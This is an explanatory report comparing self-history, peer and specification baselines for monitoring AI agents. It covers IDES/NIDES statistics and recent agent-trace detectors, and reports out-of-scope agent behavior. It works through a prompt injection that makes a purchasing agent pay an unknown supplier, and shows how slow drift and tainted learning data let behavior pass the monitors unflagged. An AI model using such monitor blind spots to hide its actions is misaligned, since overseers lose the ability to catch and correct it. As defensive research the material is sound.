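# Own History, Peers or Written Specifications as the Reference for Detecting Anomalous AI Agent Behavior

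## What it means to call an agent's behavior anomalous

Anomaly detection is the search for events that do not fit an expected pattern. Banks use it to find stolen cards, and security teams have used it since the 1980s to find intruders on computer systems. Companies have recently begun applying it to AI agents. An AI agent is a software system in which a model, usually a large language model, pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of steps with little human direction. An agent may search a customer database or pay an invoice. It may also do the wrong thing, for instance because its model has a flaw or because an attacker has hidden instructions in a document it reads. Anomaly detection is attractive because nobody can list all such failures in advance, and it requires only a description of normal behavior, although deciding what is normal is difficult.

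### Agents, traces and monitors

An agent acts through tools, which are outside programs it can operate. A tool call is one request to a tool, with an input (such as a supplier and a quantity) and an output (such as a confirmation or an error). The trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's steps, including its tool calls with their inputs and outputs, and a session is one run of the agent on a task. A monitor is a program or person that examines traces and flags some of them for review. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of how to run such systems, places anomaly detection after data collection and before fault diagnosis. The detector identifies which agent in a group went wrong and at which step, which shows where to start looking for the cause.

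Some monitors work with counts instead of full traces. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a product that the security firm Exabeam launched in April 2026 builds profiles of users and their agents from request volumes, token usage (roughly, the amount of text a model reads and writes), tool invocations, web sessions and outbound activity. Counts are easy to store and compare, but a $400 payment changes them by the same amount whether it goes to the right supplier or the wrong one.

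Either kind of monitor needs a record, and many organizations do not have a full one. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every agent action. Short-lived agents are particularly hard to follow. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) includes an example from a software company's security chief, in which AI activity lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team may see the network traffic and still not know which agent produced it. The team then cannot compare the agent with its own past, and an agent created for a single job has no past.

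### Three references

Suppose a company has 30 purchasing agents of the same kind. Each agent reads invoices, checks them against orders and pays suppliers, making about 40 tool calls a day. They share one written rule: "pay only approved suppliers, at most $5,000". If one of the agents makes 60 tool calls one day, is that anomalous?

Suppose an agent makes 60 calls on the last day of the quarter. Over the previous 30 days, its daily count had a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 4, so 60 is five standard deviations above the mean and far outside its usual range. The other 29 agents made between 55 and 65 calls each that day, so the count is normal compared with theirs. The 60 calls also comply with the written rule, which limits suppliers and amounts but not the number of calls. Because the same trace can be judged either way, "anomalous" has no meaning until someone chooses a reference,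 which is whatever a monitor compares behavior with to decide whether it is normal or anomalous.

With self-history as the reference, the monitor compares an agent with its own earlier behavior. It uses a stretch of past data, called the reference window, to compute a baseline, which is a statistical summary of normal behavior. If x_i(t) describes what agent i did on day t, a window of W days means comparing x_i(t) with x_i(t − W), …, x_i(t − 1). This requires deciding what counts as the same agent. For example, a purchasing agent keeps its account and duties when the company replaces the model inside it, and someone has to decide whether the old history still applies.

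A peer cohort is a reference that the monitor builds from the current behavior of other agents expected to act alike. The monitor compares x_i(t) with x_j(t) for every other agent j in the cohort on the same day. It can again summarize the cohort as a baseline, but it needs no past data from agent i, so it can judge a new agent on its first day. The cohort must be chosen sensibly, because an agent that buys food for the cafeteria and one that buys steel for the factory may differ for good reasons.

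A specification is a written statement of permitted, required or intended behavior, in formal rules or plain language. The purchasing rule is easy to state formally as a requirement that every payment go to a supplier on the approved list and be no more than $5,000. One payment that fails either condition is enough to show a violation. A plain-language instruction such as "get good value" is also a specification, although a person or another model has to interpret it.

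A rule's origin matters more than its form when deciding what kind of reference it is. *TraceAegis* (2025), a detector for language-model agents, uses a model to turn observed behavior into concise rules for later use. These rules belong with the baselines, even though they look like a specification, because they are derived from what agents did rather than from what someone decided agents should do.

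A monitor can also measure an agent's past behavior and judge it against a written specification. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, defines a "behavioural fingerprint" as a set of measured values over a time window. For an example agent and a window of 30 days, the fingerprint contains a response time of 220 milliseconds, a refusal rate of 3% and an average trade of $5,000. The agent's documentation specifies responses in under 200 milliseconds, so the mismatch raises a flag. If the agent had taken 220 milliseconds for a year, a comparison with its own past would not have raised one.

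The three references also give different results for events more serious than a response time, as the table shows for the purchasing agents. The new tool in the first row is a currency converter that the company allows and the other agents use regularly. In the second row, the agents previously referred late invoices to a person but now pay them without asking.

| Event | Self-history | Peer cohort | Specification |
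|---|---|---|---|
| One agent uses a permitted tool for the first time | Anomalous | Normal | Permitted |
| All 30 agents turn lenient on late invoices after a model update | Anomalous at first | Normal | Not covered by the rule |
| One agent has paid an unapproved supplier since its first day | Normal | Anomalous | Violation |

The agent's own history reveals the change in how it handles late invoices only at first, because a baseline that keeps taking in new data will soon include the lenient payments as normal, a process known as absorption. Comparison with the peer cohort does not reveal the change even on the day of the update, since all 30 agents changed together. The payments to the unapproved supplier have been in the agent's own history from the start, so there is no change to detect. Comparison with the peer cohort reveals them only because the other 29 agents behave differently.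 If all 30 had paid that supplier since their first day, only the written rule would expose the payments.

### Anomalous and harmful

An anomaly is a difference from a reference, whereas harm depends on consequences, so either can occur without the other. The agent's first use of the currency converter is anomalous compared with its own history but does no damage. The payments to the unapproved supplier may cost the company a great deal, even though they are normal compared with that history.

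Harmless anomalies are common among people too. A healthcare security leader whom Pogorelec cites described authorized users who log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A monitor that treats a login after a long absence as suspicious will flag people who are doing their jobs.

Evidence from network security is discouraging about detecting harmful behavior that isn't anomalous. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in security logs, points out that many automated programs on networks run persistently within stable patterns by design and often imitate legitimate use. A detector that looks for sharp deviations may never flag them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect a loss of control over AI from public information, raises a similar concern about AI. One expert interviewed for it warned that a sufficiently advanced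 AI could make itself indistinguishable from legitimate activity, but still considered anomaly detection the best available approach to threats that nobody has seen before. According to other interviews for the study, signatures of known threats, curated by people, have historically worked better than automated anomaly flags. These views are compatible because a signature is in effect a written prohibition, and someone has to know about an attack before writing one.

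The literature does not always distinguish unusual behavior from suspicious behavior, so the meaning of "anomaly" can vary between papers. *ProvAgent* (2026), an intrusion detector, uses the word to mean something close to "attack". It has a language model compare a suspect with its most similar known counterpart and with benign peers. It instructs the model that inconsistency "does NOT automatically indicate anomaly" and that it should raise a flag only when the differing behavior is suspicious in itself.

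Calling an agent's behavior "out of scope" means judging it against a specification, since an intended scope is a specification even if it is poorly documented. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reported a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates in which 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), the firm questioned 202 IT and security leaders on behalf of Cequence Security. The 65% figure therefore doesn't show how many of these actions would have stood out against a baseline. An agent that exceeds its scope in the same way every day, for example, would be consistent with its own history.

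### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when bad sessions are rare. Take a large operator whose agents run 100,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are bad. Its monitor detects 99% of bad sessions and has a false alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of normal sessions. The expected numbers per day are:

- true alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10
- false alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 = 999.9, or about 1,000

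So only about one alarm in a hundred is real. In general, if b is the share of sessions that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

Raising the detection rate d to 100% leaves the share of real alarms at about 1%, because the 1,000 false alarms remain. Lowering the false alarm rate f has a much larger effect. At 0.1%, 9% of alarms are real, and at 0.01%, or one normal session in 10,000, half are. Reviewing 1,010 alarms at ten minutes each would take 168 hours, a working day for 21 people, and Pogorelec notes that investigating unusual activity can take hours.

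The unit that the monitor evaluates also matters. The 30 purchasing agents together make about 1,200 tool calls a day. A monitor that evaluated each call separately and flagged 1% of the normal ones would raise about 12 false alarms a day.

Security vendors face this problem in practice. Sophos (2026) describes the task as finding a single threat among billions of events, and cites "extreme class imbalance" (the rarity of bad events among good ones) as one reason general reasoning models do not replace specialized detection systems. Similarly, *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AI-related alerts to security teams rose by 685% from February to June 2026, and that 94.1% of these alerts were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. About one alert in 17 was therefore real, which is clearly better than in the worked example, but not necessarily because the monitors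 were better. The detection and false alarm rates in the worked example would give the same share if 62 sessions per 100,000 were bad instead of 10.

Combining references does not remove the difficulty. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever behavior deviates from any one of three references, and each reference has a false alarm rate of 1%, it can raise nearly 3,000 false alarms a day. A monitor that raises an alarm only when behavior deviates from all three would raise far fewer, but it would miss every event in the table above, including the payments to the unapproved supplier.

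### What security teams report about their baselines

On November 5, 2026, the security firm Abnormal AI published a survey of security professionals about behavioral monitoring. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reported that 46% of them said they were unable to establish safe baselines for the activity of AI agents. In Pogorelec's account, respondents rated how well their organizations could establish and maintain baselines for normal agent behavior, and nearly half chose "not at all effective". The headline of the press release on Abnormal AI's *News & Press* page makes a stronger claim, that nearly half of security teams "Can't Tell What Normal Behavior Looks Like for AI Agents". It is stronger because a team may have a fair idea of what its agents normally do and still be unable to maintain a baseline.

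The firm also stands to gain from a widespread lack of baselines. In July, Abnormal AI (2026) described its business as "learning what normal looks like for every identity" and detecting deviations from it, and one of its products looks for risky agent behavior in cloud systems. The figure may still be right, but the survey collected opinions and did not test anyone's monitoring.

The other answers are more mixed than the headline. About two in five respondents rated their organizations very or extremely effective at the same task, which leaves only around one in seven in between. Some 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behavior from non-human identities (the accounts that software uses, including agents) than from people. Yet 76.2% reported baselines for user sign-ins, and only about half reported them for AI agents. These answers are hard to reconcile, and the Cequence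 survey is another reason to be careful with self-assessment. SecureWorld reported that 94% of respondents to that survey were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, while 33% had done the work to ensure it.

Part of the trouble may be that an agent can choose steps nobody specified and enter systems that the person who assigned the task never uses. Pogorelec explains that to judge such a step, a security team may need to know what the agent was asked to do and whose permissions it used. A summary of last month's activity may contain neither. But the survey question covered only baselines, so a company that rated itself "not at all effective" could still check every payment against its list of approved suppliers.

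## SRI's IDES: a profile learned from the user's own past

Researchers built baselines for human users long before companies had AI agents to monitor. In the early 1980s SRI International, a research institute in California, began studying whether the activity records computers already kept could reveal intruders. Someone who logs in with a stolen password passes every access check, but is unlikely to use the same programs and files at the same hours as the account's owner. The research led to the Intrusion-Detection Expert System (IDES), which used each user's own history as its reference.

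### Denning's model

Dorothy Denning, then a computer scientist at SRI, set out the ideas behind IDES in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). In Denning's terms, a subject is whoever acts on a computer system, normally a user, and an object is whatever the subject acts on, such as a file or a program. Each action produces an audit record of the subject, the action, the object, any error, the resources used and the time. A profile is a statistical description of how a subject normally behaves toward an object. These terms fit the purchasing agents well, since an agent is a subject, a supplier's account is an object, a tool call in the trace is an audit record, and the profile is a baseline.

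Denning listed several statistical tests. One of them needs only the mean m and standard deviation s of a subject's past values. It flags a new value x if

|x − m| > d × s

for some chosen number d. Chebyshev's inequality, a general result in probability theory, guarantees that a value falls more than d standard deviations from the mean with a probability of at most 1/d². With d = 4 the bound is 1/16, or 6.25%. For the purchasing agent with a mean of 40 calls a day and a standard deviation of 4, the test flags any day with fewer than 24 or more than 56, including the 60 calls at the end of the quarter.

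Because the bound holds for every distribution, it is loose for most of them. At 6.25%, the company's 30 agents could produce nearly two false alarms a day. If the counts follow a normal distribution, the probability is about 0.006%, or one false alarm roughly every year and a half. Both figures assume that the true mean and deviation are known and stay the same.

With this test, nobody has to set limits in advance, and each subject gets limits that suit it, so an agent that normally makes 200 calls a day does not raise an alarm for being busier than the others. Denning also suggested giving recent values more weight than old ones. IDES adopted this weighting, which makes the baseline a rolling one.

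### How IDES scored recent activity

Harold Javitz and Alfonso Valdes, who worked on IDES at SRI, published its statistical method in 1991. *A Real-Time Intrusion-Detection Expert System (IDES)* (Lunt, Tamaru and colleagues, 1992) gave a fuller account. At that time, one version of IDES was monitoring a network of workstations at SRI and another was monitoring an IBM mainframe at the FBI.

IDES tracked many measures of each user's behavior, such as which files the user opened and how much processor time each action took. It kept a frequency table for each measure. File names and commands were already categories, and IDES sorted numerical values into 32 ranges, or bins. In a similar profile of a purchasing agent, one table might hold the share of calls that go to each tool, and another the share of payments in each size range.

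Every night, usually around midnight, IDES aged the table and added the day's activity. Let W_m(k) be the number of records on day k that fall in category m, and W(k) the day's total. The weighted number of records N and the share P_m of category m then change as follows:

- N(k) = λ × N(k − 1) + W(k)
- P_m(k) = [λ × N(k − 1) × P_m(k − 1) + W_m(k)] / N(k)

SRI recommended a half-life of 30 days, which means λ = 2^(−1/30) ≈ 0.977. Records from 30 days ago count half as much as today's, and records from 60 days ago a quarter as much. *Detecting Unusual Program Behavior Using the Statistical Component* (Anderson, Lunt and colleagues, 1995) defines a profile's effective length as the sum of all the weights. Here that is 1/(1 − λ), or about 44 days.

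The designers chose gradual aging over a plain window of past data for reasons given in *The NIDES Statistical Component* (Javitz and Valdes, 1994), which describes IDES's successor, the Next-Generation Intrusion-Detection Expert System (NIDES). A window requires the system to store every value inside it, whereas aging takes one multiplication and one addition. There is also no natural date that separates current behavior from past behavior, and the designers wanted older behavior to lose influence smoothly.

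To judge recent activity, NIDES kept a second, short-term profile, in which a record lost half its weight after about 100 further records. If g_m is the share of category m in the short-term profile and f_m its share in the long-term profile, the difference between the two is

Q = Σ (g_m − f_m)² / V_m,

where V_m is the variance to be expected in g_m because it rests on few records. The sum rises when something new appears and also when something familiar disappears. A purchasing agent that stopped checking invoices against orders would therefore increase Q, even if it did nothing it had not done before.

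A large Q is not necessarily unusual, because a few hundred records always differ somewhat from the average of several months. An agent may spend a whole morning on one supplier. NIDES therefore kept a history of Q itself, again in 32 bins with a 30-day half-life, and looked up the share p of past values that were in the same bin or a higher one. It converted p to a score S on a common scale: a p of 5% gave 1.96, and smaller values of p gave higher scores, up to a cap of 4. The overall score was the average of the squared scores on all n measures,

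T² = (S₁² + … + S_n²) / n,

and NIDES raised an alarm when T² exceeded a threshold taken from the user's own history. Averaging has a cost. The expected value of T² in normal use is about 1, and with 20 measures, one measure at the cap raises it only to about 1.75. A purchasing agent that behaved normally except in its choice of suppliers might not stand out.

Some misbehavior does not change the frequencies. NIDES scored each measure separately, so it could not detect unusual combinations. If an agent normally pays a steel supplier $4,000 and an office supplier $40, swapping the two amounts does not change how often each supplier or each amount appears. NIDES also largely ignored the order of events, so an agent that began paying invoices before checking them would look the same as one that checked first. Javitz and Valdes considered tracking sequences of three events but noted that even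 20 basic events can form 8,000 such sequences, most too rare to have a meaningful frequency.

Like any profile learned from a user's own past, the IDES profile treated habitual violations as normal. Javitz and Valdes gave the example of a user who routinely exploited a flaw in the operating system to gain full control of the machine. SRI used a separate set of written rules to catch known violations and regarded the statistical part as a last resort, for misuse that nobody had thought to write a rule against.

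### How a rolling baseline absorbs drift

Gradual change is a more general problem, because a rolling baseline can come to accept behavior that was never normal before. The calculation below, which is this report's own, shows how this can happen with Denning's weighted mean and deviation. It combines Denning's test with the 30-day half-life of IDES. IDES used frequency bins, so the exact figures do not apply to it.

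Let x_t be one number that describes an agent's behavior on day t, such as its count of tool calls. After the nightly update, a value that is j days old has weight (1 − λ)λ^j, so the mean and variance are

- m_t = (1 − λ) Σ λ^j x_(t−j)
- s_t² = (1 − λ) Σ λ^j (x_(t−j) − m_t)²

with both sums running over j = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The next day's value is z = (x_(t+1) − m_t) / s_t deviations from the profile, and the test flags it if z is above 4 or below −4.

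Now suppose that x has been rising by a constant amount c every day for a long time, with no other variation. The average age of the data in the profile is λ/(1 − λ), or 42.8 days. The mean is therefore 42.8c below the latest value in the profile and 43.8c, or c/(1 − λ), below the next one. But the drift has also spread out the data from which the test computes its deviation. The ages have a standard deviation of √λ/(1 − λ), or 43.3 days, so s_t is 43.3c. Dividing the distance by the deviation gives

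z = [c/(1 − λ)] / [c√λ/(1 − λ)] = 1/√λ ≈ 1.01.

The speed c cancels because faster drift moves the agent farther from its old mean but widens the measured spread in the same proportion. Ordinary day-to-day variation makes z smaller by adding to the spread. Once the profile has adjusted, an agent drifting steadily at any speed therefore settles at no more than about one deviation from its profile, far below the threshold of four.

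The only chance of detection is soon after the drift begins, while the profile still consists mainly of old behavior. If c is measured in the agent's original standard deviations, the expected value of z on day k of the drift is approximately

z_k = c(1 + A) / √(1 + c²(B − A²)),

where A is the sum of λ^i, and B the sum of (2i − 1)λ^i, for i from 1 to k − 1. The table compares this with a baseline frozen just before the drift began.

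| Day of drift | Rolling, 0.1 a day | Frozen, 0.1 a day | Rolling, 1 a day | Frozen, 1 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 3.90 | 7 |
| 14 | 1.13 | 1.4 | 3.13 | 14 |
| 30 | 1.54 | 3.0 | 2.15 | 30 |
| 41 | 1.52 | 4.1 | 1.85 | 41 |
| 90 | 1.23 | 9.0 | 1.30 | 90 |
| 365 | 0.99 | 36.5 | 1.01 | 365 |

A frozen baseline flags the faster drift on day 5 and the slower one on day 41. With the rolling baseline, the faster drift peaks at 3.9 on day 7, just under the threshold, and then appears more normal every day even though the agent keeps moving away from its original behavior. These are expected values, and the variation in real behavior would probably push the faster drift over the threshold at least once in its first two weeks. The slower drift never gets above 1.55 and would very rarely raise an alarm.

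For a purchasing agent, a drift of 0.1 deviations raises its daily calls by 0.4 each day. After a year, it makes about 186 calls a day instead of 40, but the test still puts it one deviation from normal. The wider spread also makes sudden changes harder to detect. Before the drift, 16 extra calls in a day reached the threshold. A year later, it takes about 53 calls above the trend.

By the same reasoning, a plain window of W days gives a limit of √3 × √((W + 1)/(W − 1)), which is 1.79 for a 30-day window. That is somewhat higher but still less than half the threshold, so recency weighting is not the cause.

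The frequency bins of NIDES also cause steady drift to count as normal for a user, because NIDES compares the difference Q with earlier values of Q. Suppose that steady drift keeps Q in a range it had never reached before. On the first day, no past value is as high, and S is at its cap of 4. If the number of records is the same every day, then after three nightly updates the new range holds 6.7% of the history of Q, and S has fallen to about 1.8. After 30 updates, the range holds half of the history, and S is about 0.7.

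Low activity can also make new behavior harder to detect. Javitz and Valdes noted that the short-term profile can contain activity from before the last nightly update, which the long-term profile already includes and which "will tend to be assessed as normal". They did not consider this a concern, and it hardly affected SRI's own users, who each generated about 2,000 records per day. But a purchasing agent makes only 40 calls a day, so at the end of a day about three quarters of the weight in its short-term profile would come from earlier days. One day makes up only 2.3% of a mature long-term profile, which is too little to make new behavior typical, but the older calls would still dilute that day's calls in the short-term profile.

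SRI's main measure of detection could not have revealed absorption. Javitz and Valdes ran one user's normal records through another user's profile, simulating one person using another's account, and counted how often NIDES raised an alarm. This tested an abrupt change of user, the case in which self-history works best. They reported that NIDES performed very well in three quite different environments. Lunt and colleagues did recognize that users might change their behavior gradually, perhaps on purpose, and planned trend tests to measure how fast a profile was changing.

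### Rolling and frozen baselines

The table leaves out harmless drift, so it does not settle the matter in favor of frozen baselines. People change jobs and their software changes. Javitz and Valdes wrote that profiles change constantly with users' legitimate work, and required any suitable method to update them at least once a day without human help. They were also doubtful about collecting data until every combination of actions had a reliable frequency, because the user would have changed jobs "or possibly died" by then.

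Even with profiles that kept updating to reflect recent behavior, Lunt and colleagues expected hundreds of reported anomalies a day in a community of thousands of users, enough to occupy several people on every shift. They assumed that most would have an innocent explanation, such as a promotion, a new office or new equipment. With frozen profiles, each of these changes would keep causing alarms until somebody reset the profile.

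Suppose that a purchasing agent takes over a second department's invoices and from then on makes 60 calls a day instead of 40. A baseline frozen before the change places it five deviations from normal every day. With the rolling mean and deviation, z is 5.0 on the first day and 3.9 on the second, so there is a single alarm. Even a much larger change does not produce many more. After n nightly updates, a permanent jump of any size has a z of at most

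√(λⁿ / (1 − λⁿ)),

which is 6.5 after one update, 4.6 after two and 3.7 after three. Apart from ordinary variation, no permanent jump can therefore raise alarms on more than three days.

This is convenient when the 20 extra calls come from the second department's invoices. But if they are payments that an attacker has induced the agent to make, the security team gets one alarm, and if it dismisses that alarm or is too busy to check it, the payments become part of the baseline. The rolling baseline treats both cases the same because it contains no information about whether anyone approved the change.

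A longer half-life makes gradual drift easier to detect but causes more false alarms. With a half-life of a year, a drift of 0.1 deviations a day peaks at about 3.9 instead of 1.55, and ordinary variation on top of that would very likely trigger an alarm within a few months. But the harmless move from 40 to 60 calls would raise an alarm on 11 days instead of one. Steady drift would still eventually settle at about one deviation, because 1/√λ gets closer to 1 as the half-life grows.

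With a frozen baseline, new behavior counts as normal only after somebody has reviewed and accepted it. This is practical for 30 agents whose duties change twice a year, but much less so for the 2,000-user system that Javitz and Valdes used as an example. NIDES could update each profile in that system in about a second and would finish within tens of minutes after midnight. A company could also use a rolling baseline for daily alarms and a frozen copy for a monthly check of how far each agent has moved. The monthly check would require one review per agent, and in the example of slow drift it would show a change of three deviations after the first month and six after the second.

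### New subjects

A profile learned from past behavior is of little use for a new subject. Suppose a new purchasing agent makes 38, 40 and 42 calls on its first three days. The mean is 40 and the standard deviation is 1.6, so Denning's test with d = 4 would flag a fourth day with 47 calls. But three days are too few to show how much the count varies, and an agent whose true standard deviation is 4 would make 47 or more calls fairly often.

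Denning's remedy was to start with wide limits and narrow them as data accumulated. Anderson and colleagues describe how NIDES first gathered data until its frequency tables were reasonably stable, then measured how much recent activity usually differed from them. They applied the method to programs instead of people, to detect programs running under another's name, and built profiles of the legitimate programs before testing for impostors. The monitor offers little protection until such a learning period ends.

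The problem also returns whenever the basis of comparison changes. Lunt and colleagues warned that switching a measure on or off would very likely cause false alarms until the profiles had adapted. Replacing the language model inside an agent may alter many measures at once. A company that keeps the old profile can expect a burst of alarms for a few days. Starting a new profile avoids the alarms but leaves the company without a baseline when it knows least about how the agent behaves.

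Wide early limits also make it easier for a new user to hide abuse. Denning warned that a user could behave oddly from the start so that later abuse would match the profile. More data does not help, because each day of odd behavior reinforces the profile. Denning proposed comparing new users with their peers.

SRI considered a milder form of the same idea. Lunt and colleagues planned to give different subjects different default profiles, and Javitz and Valdes suggested starting some statistics near the average for similar users. A borrowed profile provides a standard from the first day, but it loses weight over time like any other data. If it starts with the weight of a mature profile, it will have lost half of that weight after 30 days and seven eighths after 90, replaced by data from the agent's own behavior, even if that behavior is odd.

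## TraceAegis and related detectors: normal tool use learned from recorded runs

Several recent detectors for AI agents learn from whole runs, including the order of events, which NIDES largely ignored. One is *TraceAegis*, which researchers at the National University of Singapore and the financial technology company Ant Group published in October 2025. Like IDES, it uses self-history as its reference, learning from recorded runs of the agent it will monitor.

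### How TraceAegis learns what is normal

TraceAegis reads the log of a gateway, a program through which the agent's tool calls pass. The log shows each tool's input and output and the order of the calls. TraceAegis does not need the agent's prompts or its reasoning, which a company may be unable to obtain. It builds its profile from a set of normal runs in four steps:

1. It gives each tool a level. A tool starts at the earliest position it takes in any run, and an algorithm then lowers levels until they are consistent across all runs. Tools that appear in either order end up on the same level.
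2. It splits each run into units that contain one call per level. A run with two tools on the same level becomes two units.
3. A language model reads each unit, names its main behavior and writes a set of conditions for each call. In a clinic, a unit might show that a patient with knee pain received a referral to orthopedics.
4. The model merges all units with the same sequence of tools into one rule. If other patients had arm pain, the rule for orthopedics covers both knee and arm pain.

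To check a new run, TraceAegis splits it in the same way. It flags the run if any unit has a tool sequence that did not occur in the learning data. Otherwise, a language model compares the conditions in each unit with those in the corresponding rule. The conditions must match for every call, but one pair of similar items, such as "chest pain" and "chest discomfort", is enough for a match.

### A run of the purchasing agent

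Suppose that the purchasing agent has one tool for paying for materials and another for paying for office supplies, and that each run handles one invoice. The learning data contain three sequences:

- read invoice → find order → pay for materials → update stock
- read invoice → find order → update stock → pay for materials
- read invoice → find order → pay for office supplies

Reading the invoice gets level 1, finding the order gets level 2, and both payment tools and the stock update get level 3. A run that pays for materials and updates the stock therefore splits into two units, one ending in the payment and the other in the stock update. The payment rule might list steel sheet and copper wire as the invoiced goods, open orders for the same goods, and two metal suppliers with payments of up to $4,800.

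Now an invoice for printer paper contains a hidden instruction, and the agent produces this run:

- read invoice (printer paper, $400)
- find order (printer paper, $400)
- pay for materials (unknown supplier, $4,000)
- update stock (printer paper)

The run passes the structural check because both its units occur in the learning data. It fails the comparison of conditions because the rule for materials requires steel or copper on the invoice, so TraceAegis flags it. If the agent had paid before looking for the order, the run would already have failed the structural check.

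TraceAegis would probably miss other bad payments. A $9,000 payment to a familiar steel supplier breaks the company's written limit of $5,000, but the supplier's name alone is enough for a match. The result also depends on how the company has divided up its tools. With a single payment tool, one rule would cover both paper and steel, and the paper invoice would no longer look out of place. Because TraceAegis checks each run separately, it would not flag an agent whose daily calls rose from 40 to 186 as long as each run looked normal.

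A single odd run in the learning data can weaken the profile. Suppose the agent once paid an urgent invoice for materials before finding the order. The payment then appears in second position, which puts it on the same level as finding the order. Recorded runs that pay for materials now produce a unit that goes straight from the invoice to the payment, so a run that never looks for an order passes the structural check.

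More data cannot fix this, because the algorithm only lowers levels. *TraceAegis* lists among the method's properties that new data cannot invalidate a relationship it has already discovered. The profile therefore has no equivalent of the 30-day half-life in IDES, and a company that kept adding recent runs would make every new sequence normal permanently. *Skynet* (2026), another detector that learns from normal runs, represents normal behavior as several separate modes, which might keep one unusual run from loosening the standard for all others.

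### Test results for TraceAegis

Researchers usually report such tests with a score called F1. It combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of anomalies that the detector catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. When half of the test runs are abnormal, a detector that flags every run scores 0.67.

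TraceAegis introduces two test agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that submits procurement requests for a car manufacturer. Each has 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. In half of the abnormal runs, the sequence of tools is unfamiliar because a user asked for something outside the agent's job, such as a search for sensitive files, or because a tool's response contained malicious instructions. The other half have a familiar sequence but the wrong content. For example, a request for a supplier audit, which is a service, goes to the equipment division.

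For comparison, language models judged the runs without a learned profile. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V3. *TraceAegis* reports no false alarm rate, but its other figures imply that each test included 300 normal runs and produced the numbers of false alarms shown here.

| Agent and method | Unfamiliar sequences caught (of 150) | Wrong content caught (of 150) | False alarms (of 300) | F1 |
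|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement, model alone | 143 | 84 | 12 | 0.842 |
| Procurement, TraceAegis | 150 | 130 | 21 | 0.932 |
| Clinic, model alone | 120 | 113 | 15 | 0.850 |
| Clinic, TraceAegis | 141 | 148 | 10 | 0.965 |

The profile helps most in detecting runs whose sequence is familiar but whose content is wrong. The levels contribute more than the conditions. For the clinic agent, F1 fell to 0.756 without the levels and to 0.908 without the conditions. Detection also depends on the language model. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B-IT, TraceAegis missed 86 of the 150 procurement runs with wrong content.

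For the procurement agent, TraceAegis caught 53 more anomalies than the model alone but raised nine more false alarms. Its false alarm rate of 7% would be a burden. The company's 30 purchasing agents handle about 300 invoices a day at four calls per invoice, so TraceAegis would raise about 21 false alarms a day. If one of the 300 runs were bad, only about one alarm in 23 would be real.

F1 hides this problem because it depends on the share of abnormal runs in the test. If 1% of the runs were abnormal instead of half, the same detector would have an F1 of about 0.21. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 evaluations, including those of TraceAegis and Skynet. In the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal runs, 16% to 86% of the runs were abnormal, and no evaluation varied that share. False alarms do even more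 harm when the system blocks actions instead of reporting them. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) allows only tool calls that are consistent with known legitimate runs, so a false alarm can stop a valid payment.

The TraceAegis team also tested the detector on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. The company's testers planted attacks, one of which made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 altered sequences, or 94.3%. This is better evidence than the simulated clinic test because the agent was in real use, but the team did not report how many false alarms the detector raised on the agent's normal runs.

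### Detectors that learn from correct work

A detector can also learn what good work looks like in general, without any records of the agent it will monitor. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained a small neural network on 5,752 pairs of a task and a valid plan, taken from two public datasets that cover banking and telecom work, among other things. The network turns the task into one list of 128 numbers and the plan into another. It is trained to place each plan close to its own task and far from other tasks, and to reconstruct the plan's steps from the 128 numbers. A plan should therefore stand out if it doesn't suit its task or if its steps form an unfamiliar kind of sequence.

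To make anomalies, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into valid plans. In one telecom task about roaming charges and phone upgrades, it added a search for new apps to download. Trajectory Guard reached an F1 of 0.88 on one dataset and 0.94 on the other. It took 32 milliseconds per plan on a graphics processor, while general language models took 557 to 735 milliseconds through an online service. The best of those models had a slightly higher combined F1, 0.95 against 0.92, so Trajectory Guard's main advantage is speed. Trajectory Guard's precision and recall imply a false alarm rate of about 5%.

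Advani also tested the detector on recorded attacks and failures from two outside sources, where it caught 86% and 92%. These sources contained no normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have caught 100%. On plans of more than ten steps, a larger share of the detector's alarms were false, because 128 numbers cannot hold all the details of a long valid sequence.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began with correct solutions to 13 kinds of tasks, including mathematics, programming and web navigation. They inserted an error at a chosen step and had a language model continue from there as if nothing had happened. Some errors made the task fail. Others added useless steps, or made the agent carry on when the task was impossible or already finished. Because they chose the step, they knew where each run went wrong. They paired 31,742 corrupted runs with their originals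 and trained a language model with four billion parameters to report whether a run was anomalous and where the first error occurred.

On held-out test runs, TrajAD scored 81.8% on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognizing normal and anomalous runs. The same model without the special training scored 70.4%. The difference was much larger for locating the error, where TrajAD was right in 53.75% of cases and no model without that training exceeded 10%.

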